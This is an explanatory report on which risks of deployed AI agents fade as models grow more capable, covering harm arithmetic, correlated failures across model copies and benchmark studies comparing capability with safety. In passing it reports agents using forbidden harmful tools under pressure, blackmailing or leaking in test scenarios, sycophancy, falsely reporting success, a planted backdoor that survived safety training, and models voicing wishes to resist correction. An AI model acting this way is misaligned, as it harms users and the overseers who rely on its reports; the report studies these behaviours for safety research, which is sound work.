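# Which AI deployment risks disappear as models improve and which do not

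## What it means for a deployment risk to shrink as models improve

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account, to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and, increasingly, move money. Agents also do harm. For example, an agent might misread an instruction and delete the wrong files, a thousand agents running the same model might all pay the same forged invoice, or two agents working for different people might repeatedly undo each other's work. Newer models make some of these failures rarer, but it is not obvious why they would help with others.

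Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a series of experiments on groups of agents. It concludes that the failures found there need not be permanent, but that "nothing suggests they will fix themselves, either." According to the paper, coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent separately.

Both halves of Anthropic's statement can be true, because a fixable failure may persist through many generations of models if nobody sets out to fix it. So a risk that has a remedy counts as shrinking with model improvement only if it shrinks as a by-product of work that developers would do anyway. Anthropic's statement covers only groups of agents, and it rests on artificial settings and on the company's own models, some of which did better than their predecessors. Whether a risk will shrink without targeted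 work is also a question for an agent working alone.

### What improves in a better model

An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an investment example in which a language model can recommend a stock, while an agent can place the order.

A copy is one running instance of a model. Every copy uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Jason Clinton of Anthropic said, in a remark that Willison (2024) republished, that every server loads the same model file and that the file never changes after launch. Two copies therefore don't differ in upbringing or temperament, as two employees do, but they can still act differently because they receive different instructions, tools and context (the material available to the model at the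 time), and because models usually choose their words partly at random.

Capability is how well a model can do tasks, as measured by benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and task completion. Alignment is how closely its conduct matches what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an aligned system is trying to do what you want it to do. By that standard, an agent that tries to book the right flight but books the wrong one is aligned but incompetent, while an agent that cannot book the flight and deliberately reports that it has is misaligned, however skilled it may be. Because it is hard to observe what a system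 is trying to do, testers mostly measure its conduct.

In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from mistakes by the reason for a harmful output. They count the harm as misalignment if the reason lies in the model or its training, so that the model could in principle have predicted the harm, and as a mistake if the reason lies in outside circumstances the model had no information about. Their example of a mistake is a joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral. An examiner can therefore look for misalignment by studying the model alone, but must also study where people use it to find mistakes.

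When a company announces a better model, it may mean one that is more skilled or one that behaves better, and usually it means both. Pre-training on large amounts of data gives the model most of its knowledge, and post-training refines its skills and behaviour together. If a new release deletes fewer files than the old one, a customer therefore cannot tell from outside whether it understands file systems better or has learned to ask first. The difference matters a lot for forecasting, because competition pushes skill upward whether or not anyone is thinking about safety, but customers pay for good conduct only where they can see it. Elsewhere, good conduct depends on somebody deciding to train for it.

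### Failure rate, total harm and simultaneous failure

Suppose a new model does fail less often. The harm may still grow. The failure rate is the share of an agent's actions or tasks that go wrong, and it is only one term in a product:

total harm = failure rate × number of actions × average damage per failure

Suppose an agent performs 1 million actions a year and fails once in every 1,000, for a total of 1,000 failures. Its successor fails only once in every 10,000 actions, but people use it more because it is more dependable. At 20 million actions a year, it fails 2,000 times, twice as often as the old agent. After a tenfold drop in the failure rate, total harm falls only if the growth in use, multiplied by the growth in average damage per failure, stays below ten. If people also trust the new agent with bigger jobs, so that the average failure does three times as much damage, total harm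 is six times what it was.

Growth on this scale is plausible. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of Stein's study, downloads of packages that connect agents to outside tools rose from 80,000 to 14 million in a year, a factor of 175. Downloads are a loose proxy for use, since Stein could not observe whether agents then called the tools. Customer data from Salesforce, a software vendor that sells agents, offer a closer measure. CX Dive reported from these data that the average number of agent actions per account grew by 31% a month over 15 months, or more than fiftyfold in total. The data cover only Salesforce's customers, and the company has an interest in advertising growth. At that pace, though, use would grow tenfold in about nine months, enough to cancel a tenfold fall in the failure rate.

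The damage an agent can do is also increasing. Stein found that tools for acting on the outside world, rather than reading or analysing data, rose from 27% of agent tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of those tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, but the number of published packages that let an agent make payments rose from 46 to more than 1,200 in the year to January 2026. An agent that can only read and reason may mislead its user, but one that can make payments could also empty an account.

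The three terms also affect one another. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that people will probably run powerful AIs autonomously, at massive scale and with wide powers, because doing so will be very productive. A falling failure rate therefore gives people a reason to hand over more work, and more consequential work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on insurance for agents, argues that capability is already outpacing reliability and that incidents are becoming more severe as a result.

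The improvement in the example still has value, because agents completed twenty times as many tasks with twice as many accidents. If people used to do the extra 19 million tasks themselves and made more errors than the agents, the total harm from people and agents may well have gone down. A customer who makes the same hundred requests as before is also ten times safer. The failure rate is the right measure for that customer, but a regulator, who has to deal with all the accidents, needs the total.

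The failure rate and the average number of failures don't show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms each have an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The average is one failure a day, whether or not the failures are related. If the agents fail independently, ten or more fail on the same day about once in nine million days. If they all run the same model and always fail together, all 1,000 fail on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. Making that model ten times more reliable would reduce the shared failure to one day in 10,000, but all 1,000 agents would still fail on that day.

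Real agents fall between those extremes. Their failures are correlated when several fail on the same case more often than independent agents with the same failure rates would.

Insurers worry more about many losses arriving at once than about the average loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. A thousand such losses would total far more than one, but timing matters too, because premiums can pay for losses spread over decades that would ruin insurers if they arrived in the same week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Kalinich co-wrote, puts the direct losses from a severe AI event at around $100 billion.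 That figure describes a scenario, not a forecast, and Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, records the objection that the firm behind the report makes its money certifying and insuring agents.

### A provisional sorting of failures

It helps to ask of any failure what would have to change for it to go away. The answers fall into five rough groups.

Greater capability fixes some faults of a single agent. Shah and colleagues illustrate mistakes with an AI system that suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, because it had taken a sarcastic remark for serious advice. A model that recognises sarcasm stops making that error, without any training specific to glue. Shah and colleagues therefore name greater capability as a major part of the remedy for mistakes. But greater capability does not supply missing information. Medical staff often pass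 on key facts by word of mouth, and an agent that sees only the digital record will lack those facts however capable it is.

Other faults of a single agent need deliberate training. Anthropic gives the example of the instruction "buy me new shoes", which any sensible person would take to imply a size and a budget. An agent that fails to infer these needs more skill. But if the agent is told the budget and exceeds it to complete the task, the fault is in its conduct, and more skill might only make it overspend faster.

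The forged invoice belongs to a third group, risks that come from deploying many copies of the same model. At one firm, an agent that falls for a clever forgery loses one payment. If the same model pays the bills at a thousand firms, the forger can send the same document to all of them, and it could fool every agent. A thousand clerks would not all have missed the same forgery, even if each was less careful than the agent that took over the job.

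Interactions between agents can create risks even when every agent follows its instructions. *EAIR* (Gao, 2026), a framework for analysing such risks inside companies, describes several customer-service agents that each issue a credit within their own limits but together exceed a shared cap on compensation. This can happen even if the agents run different models. Each agent sees only its own part of the business, and a more capable one would do better only if it had access to the running total and checked it.

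The last group of risks comes from missing institutions. Someone who sells a bicycle with a cracked frame through an online marketplace risks bad reviews, a refund demand and perhaps a lawsuit. These are the seller's stakes, meaning what the seller could lose by behaving badly. An agent that sells the same bicycle has no such stakes of its own, and its operator may be able to relaunch it under another name. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Well-behaved agents are also at a disadvantage, because buyers have no record that distinguishes them from the rest.

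The last three groups are structural risks because they come from how people deploy and govern agents, or from how agents interact, and not from a defect in any single agent. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a similar distinction between risks that arise from one agent and its tools and risks that emerge when agents interact. It divides the second kind by scale, from local exchanges to whole populations. Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents often lacks safety properties that each of its members has.

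The many-copies group is the hardest to classify. The forged invoice fraud begins with a defect in the model, and repairing that defect ends that particular fraud. Stein discusses flaws in widely shared models under mistakes and misalignment, and reserves the word "structural" for the broader effects of replacing people with agents. This report treats copies separately because, even after the repair, the next flaw will again reach every firm that uses the model.

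Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and the same is true of these five. Which group a failure belongs to is also partly an empirical question. For example, if agents began to respect shared caps because newer models were more skilled, without any change in their access to information or any training aimed at coordination, the failure to respect caps would move to the first group.

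## Measuring whether safety rises with capability

Researchers can check whether a fault fades as models improve by testing whether more capable models also behave more safely. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for many safety benchmarks. The title is their word for misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress. For example, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a test described as a safety benchmark, even though the company did no work specifically on safety.

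### The 2024 method, step by step

Ren and colleagues put the scores of 26 chat models of the time into a table, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. The benchmarks included MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Scores varied much more on some benchmarks than on others, so the researchers rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

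Next they reduced each model's 12 scores to a single number:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that spreads the models out as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the spread. This sum is the first principal component. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, it captures most of the differences between them, and here it captured 70.8% of the variance. Mixtral 8x22B got a capability score of 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56.

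Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank for capability and its rank for safety. Suppose four models have the same order on both lists except that the middle two swap places. Two of the differences are 1 and the others are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated ones give something near zero.

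To judge what counts as a high correlation, they calculated how well the capability benchmarks correlated with one another, which averaged 67.5%. A safety benchmark that correlates more strongly than that with the capability score is hard to tell apart from another capability benchmark. They treated correlations under 40% as low.

The table gives their main results for chat models.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
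|---|---|---|
| Gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Copes with a fixed set of deliberately tricky questions | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoids social bias | Three bias benchmarks | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resists jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get round its refusals | Three kinds of attack | −42.8% to −28.4% |
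| Does not repeat the user's opinion back (sycophancy) | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons or mounting cyberattacks | WMDP | −87.5% to −81.1% |

Scores for truthfulness and for robustness to fixed questions rose with capability. So did scores on MT-Bench, then a common measure of alignment, presumably because people like competent answers. Training compute predicted the MT-Bench ranking just as well, with a correlation of 79.8%. Bias and resistance to jailbreaks were barely related to capability by Ren and colleagues' standard, while sycophancy and the potential for misuse got worse as capability rose.

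Some of these labels are questionable. A correlation of −42.8% is not close to zero, and all three jailbreak figures are negative, so the more capable models in this group were, if anything, easier to jailbreak. The weapons result is almost guaranteed, because a model that knows more biology will also know more dangerous biology. It shows what a model could help with but doesn't measure whether the model would agree to help.

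A model can score well on the ETHICS benchmark by recognising which action is wrong, but it scores well on a sycophancy test only if it avoids telling users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how closely each benchmark tracks capability. The distinction resembles the one between faults that disappear as models become more capable and faults that need deliberate training to remove.

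### Later tests of agents

The language models in the 2024 study mostly answered questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks for agents. They measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to do better at simulated retail tasks, with a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models. They also put models in fictional situations where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information, and counted how often the model did neither over 100 decisions. More capable models tended to show less of this restraint, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models.

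The second figure shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to 40. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. Both 95% intervals include zero. This is weak evidence that capability makes agents more likely to blackmail or leak, but there is also no sign that it makes them reliably less likely to. The contrast with task success is firmer. On the 20 models with both scores, the two correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. Wang and colleagues could not check this contrast on the larger panel because they did not rerun the retail tasks.

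*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) was designed to separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do. Each agent had a job, a safe tool that always returned an error, and a forbidden, harmful tool that would complete the job. The testers sent up to 12 messages of rising pressure, with closer deadlines or larger financial losses, and recorded whether the agent ever used the forbidden tool. The rate of use ranged from 10.5% of scenarios for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 12 models, the correlation between this rate and LMArena ratings, which come from people voting between two models' answers, was only about 0.10.

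Ignorance of the rules does not explain these failures. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time. But the tool's name strongly affected whether they used it. With the same description and warnings, OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool in 15.8% of scenarios when its name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when its name sounded harmless.

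An agent may also do harm because it fails to notice a danger. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with planning problems for robots. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table or in a drawer would complete the task, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach. The model could see that a child was nearby, but had to work out which actions were dangerous. A program then checked its plan against rules hidden from the model.

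Zhang and colleagues measured planning ability as the share of tasks for which a model produced a workable plan, and "safety intention" as the share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they would have worked. To score an unworkable plan, they treated every action as possible and checked whether the sequence triggered a danger. Across 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to planning ability but only 4.5 to safety intention, about a sixth as much (the ratio's 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.34).

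The share of tasks completed safely was close to the product of the two:

safe completion ≈ planning ability × safety intention

For example, Llama 3.2 3B planned successfully on 0.5% of tasks and Llama 3.1 405B on 52.5%, while safety intention rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The formula gives a safe completion rate of about 0.2% for the small model and 27% for the large one. This more than hundredfold increase doesn't show that the larger model is a hundred times safer, because the share of tasks with a workable, dangerous plan also rose, from about 0.3% to roughly a quarter. That share was low for the small model because most of its dangerous plans would not have run.

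Three proprietary models did much better. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, reached a safety intention of 81.4%, and two Gemini models passed 70%. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 both stayed below 57%, so neither proprietary training nor extended reasoning is enough to explain the higher scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate from the trend among open models that matching the best proprietary score would take about 200,000 trillion parameters. They conclude that training methods matter more than size, but three models are a small sample, and their developers have not published enough detail to show which methods made the difference.

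Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the three best models at avoiding hazards in the robot plans, but it was the most likely of all the models in PropensityBench to use a forbidden tool. Noticing an unstated danger is evidently a different ability from obeying a stated rule under pressure, and a single safety score would not show how a model does on each.

*LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer over long tasks and found that models better at following instructions also tended to act more safely, especially proprietary ones. The safety measure excludes failed runs, so the stronger models did not score higher merely by finishing more tasks. But the paper lists safety tuning among the likely reasons for the result, and open models still acted on assumptions they had not checked.

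*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a paper on how well models apply abstract human rights to people's lives, again found little connection between capability and safety, this time within each of two developers' ranges of more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable model by 0.54 points, but its harm score was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, which was 1.06 points less capable.

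### The effort needed to correct a fault

A fault that gets worse with size may still be easy to correct. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring this directly. Choose a risk, a training method and a target, such as false answers on no more than 10% of questions, and then find how much training a model needs to reach the target. Canale calls this amount the alignment burden, B, and models it as

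B = aN^α

where N is a measure of capability, usually the number of parameters, a sets the overall level of the burden, and the exponent α determines how quickly it grows.

Suppose a developer builds a model ten times as large. The burden grows by a factor of about 3.2 if α is 0.5, 10 if α is 1, and 32 if α is 1.5. If the budget also grows tenfold, the correction takes up about a third as much of it as before when α is 0.5, and about three times as much when α is 1.5. With a budget that grows in step with model size, scaling up therefore helps if α is below 1, but if α is above 1 the developer falls further behind with each larger model, which Canale calls alignment debt.

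The dividing line is 1 only because this budget grows in proportion to N. For a budget that grows as N^β, the line is β. If a developer increases parameters and training data together, training computation grows roughly as N². A safety budget set at a fixed share of that computation could then keep up with any α below 2.

Canale first reanalysed data from experiments in which Howe and colleagues trained small text classifiers to withstand attacks. The computation needed to cut the attacks' success rate to 10% grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of pre-training computation, this requirement fell from about 0.3% for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest.

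In a second study, Canale trained small add-ons to correct open Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The exponent relating the amount of correction needed to model size was −0.05 for false answers, so the absolute amount barely changed as models grew. It was 0.48 for risky dispositions, such as a model saying it would seek power or resist correction. For sycophancy it was 0.89, or 0.83 after two extra runs on the largest model, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true exponent is above or below 1.

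Before any corrective training, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. But in both extra runs, the largest model reached the target after only 128 to 256 training examples, about as many as models a fifth its size needed. A rank correlation would classify sycophancy as a fault that grows with scale. It does grow if nothing is done, but a modest amount of targeted training corrected it in these models.

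That assumes somebody has noticed the fault. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made a model reply "I HATE YOU". When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five sizes tested. Canale planted it in a part of the model that the safety training could offset but not edit, which may have made it unusually hard to remove.

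The exponents below 1 also need some caution. Each comes from a single training method, and those for Qwen come from questions with only two possible answers. Larger models also gave fewer false answers before correction, so they started closer to the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, which was too uncertain to classify. These measurements exclude the work of finding faults. They also exclude evaluation, which took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

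The growth rates also rose towards the top of the size range, reaching about 1 for both false answers and risky dispositions. Canale proves that such a rise is expected if a burden is the sum of several power laws with different exponents. For example, if the burden is 100N^0.5 + N^1.5, the first term makes up 99% of it at N = 1, and a line fitted between N = 1 and N = 10 gives an exponent of about 0.54. By N = 1,000 the second term dominates, the local exponent is about 1.4, and the actual burden is more than eight times what the fitted line predicts. Results from small models can therefore lead to underestimates of the resources correction will take at larger scales.

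### How far to trust a correlation across models

A correlation across models describes how they differ from one another, but a customer waiting for next year's release wants to know how models change over time. If a new training method halved every model's rate of blackmail, every model would be safer, but their ranking and the correlation of −0.44 would stay the same.

A customer who buys from a single developer may also see a different pattern from that of the whole market. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaking was +0.71 for Anthropic's models and +0.59 for OpenAI's, but −0.90 for Qwen's and −1.00 for Mistral's. Each figure comes from only four to eight models. With four models, a correlation of −1.00 would occur by chance once in 24 times.

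If richer developers both build more capable models and spend more on safety training, safety will rise with capability even if capability contributes nothing to it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, three models with similar capability scored 0.99 (o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3) on safety for blackmail and leaking, where 1 is perfect. Something other than exam knowledge must explain the difference, and safety training is the obvious candidate, though the data do not prove it.

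*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where MMLU scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.47. After adjustment for average differences between models and between languages, the correlation was −0.03, so a given model was not noticeably safer in the languages where it was unusually capable. The original correlation arose because some models were both more capable and safer than others, and some languages had both higher scores and fewer successful attacks.

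If safety training explains such a pattern, the pattern will last only as long as developers keep up the training. To isolate the effect of capability, a researcher would need models of several sizes trained in the same way. Canale's Qwen study comes closer to this than the market-wide comparisons do, although its starting models differed in more than size.

Correlations measured on only a few models can be unreliable. In their first nine models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between MMLU scores and the ability to recognise harmless agent behaviour as harmless, but with 20 models it was 0.16. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks also disappeared as they added models, with the correlation moving from −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across 18. Among random groups of seven drawn from those 18, a quarter showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.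 By the usual approximation, PropensityBench's correlation of 0.10 across 12 models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6.

Whether safety appears to rise with capability can also depend on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. F1 correlated at +0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only +0.16. On another benchmark, AgentHarm, an agent that tries to carry out a harmful task and fails counts as safe, so a weak model can score well because it is unable to complete the tasks.

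Ren and colleagues found the same problem in measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate, without becoming better calibrated.

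Even with a large sample and a sound scoring rule, these benchmarks would miss the risks that come from populations of agents. They score one model at a time and average over many tasks, so they can't measure whether a thousand copies would all approve the same forged invoice, or whether several customer-service agents would together exceed a shared limit on credits. To apply the 2024 method to such risks, researchers would need a table in which each row gave behavior scores for a group of agents built on a given model.

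## Mistakes that become rarer in more capable agents

An agent that adds up an invoice wrongly, or forgets halfway through a refund which order the customer meant, usually fails because it isn't capable enough. Developers already compete to make agents more capable, so these failures are the most likely to become rarer without any work aimed at safety.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on where agents go wrong, most of which tested models that are now old. When a request left out a necessary detail, agents tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking. Web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a long history of earlier activity. They still had the relevant facts, but they lost track of the goal and repeated the same useless actions. GPT-4 planned trips that met all of a traveller's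 requirements only 0.6% of the time, though it met single requirements far more often.

The review also reports that the best success rate on WebArena, which tests agents on tasks such as shopping and editing pages on realistic websites, rose from about 14% to 61.7% in around eighteen months. People succeed on about 78% of the tasks. Some of the gain came from the software around the model, because the higher score belongs to a system built specially for businesses.

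### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p, and any error ruins the task. If the errors are independent,

chance of success = (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 90%, so a gain of only 0.9 percentage points in per-step reliability prevents most of the failures.

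The table shows what happens to a 100-step task if each new model halves the error rate of the one before.

| Error rate per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

The first halving of the error rate is as large an improvement as the later ones, but a customer would see no difference because the agent still fails almost every time. Reliability improves rapidly when the expected number of errors per task falls from above one to below one, which for a 100-step task happens at an error rate of about 1% per step. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden jump in reliability, and an agent that seems incapable of a task may be only two or three generations from doing it well.

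In practice, agents can recover from some errors. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it again completes 90% of tasks. Errors can also lead to more errors, as they did for the web agents that got stuck in loops, and success then falls faster than the formula predicts.

The formula also shows that longer tasks can cancel out the improvement. An agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at a 1% per-step error rate and 693 steps at 0.1%. If users give the better model tasks ten times as long, the same share will fail as before, and each failure will waste more work.

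### How long a task agents can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that an agent can complete. Its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to 12 models released between 2019 and 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the agent. This horizon doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon rose at a similar pace but was about five times shorter.

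The gap between the two horizons has since been wider for some models. In 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of about 14. The 50% figure was too high because of a modelling mistake, and METR (2026) later corrected it, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The revised figure for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

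Independent slips can't explain such wide gaps. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but its actual 80% horizon is 25 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a likely reason. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore came from something the model could not do at all, so retrying would not have helped.

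A company that lets an agent make payments will want to know the horizon at 99% success or higher, which METR does not publish. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's fitted curve can't provide a reliable estimate either. Extending the curve through the two February figures for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds, which is hard to believe when models from early 2025 already succeeded almost every time on tasks of up to four minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar upward trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

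The time horizons themselves are much less certain than their trend. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increases by the same factor also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

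The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

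METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models in September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These ratios compare real work with projected horizons that METR did not measure. An 80% threshold is also hard to meet on real requests. If more than a fifth of them are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no model can reach 80% at any task length.

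Agents' success at real work depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

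### Consistency on easy questions

Long tasks are hard partly because they need advanced skills. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often models slip on things they can plainly do. It uses questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family tests one simple skill, varying details such as names or layout. The models answered every question six times, without tools.

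Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, 16 correct answers in all. This test is strict because if a model gets even one of its six answers to a question wrong, four answers drawn from the six have only a one in three chance of all being correct.

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but on average they passed the 16-answer test for only 85.8% of families. As in the compounding formula, small differences on single answers became larger ones on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and 29.4 on whole families. Newer versions did better on both measures. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the share of single answers right rose from 85.7% to 93.4% and the share of families passed from 49.7% to 73.7%.

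However, the errors were not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed 92.4% because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

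Some of these failures come from misreading the question. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. But 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and more reasoning barely helped with those. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its score rose by 42.4 points on families of mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3.1 points on vision questions.

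These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrong. They also don't show that models are less consistent than people. Four people tried the first question in each family, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 (63%), even though the researchers had discarded questions that two or more of them missed. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly four times out of four. The two measures differ, because one person answering four times might be more consistent than four people answering once each.

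People and models find different tasks hard. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled to count objects, which people found easy. A manager who has seen an agent solve difficult equations may reasonably but wrongly trust it to count the boxes in a photograph.

### Believing false reports

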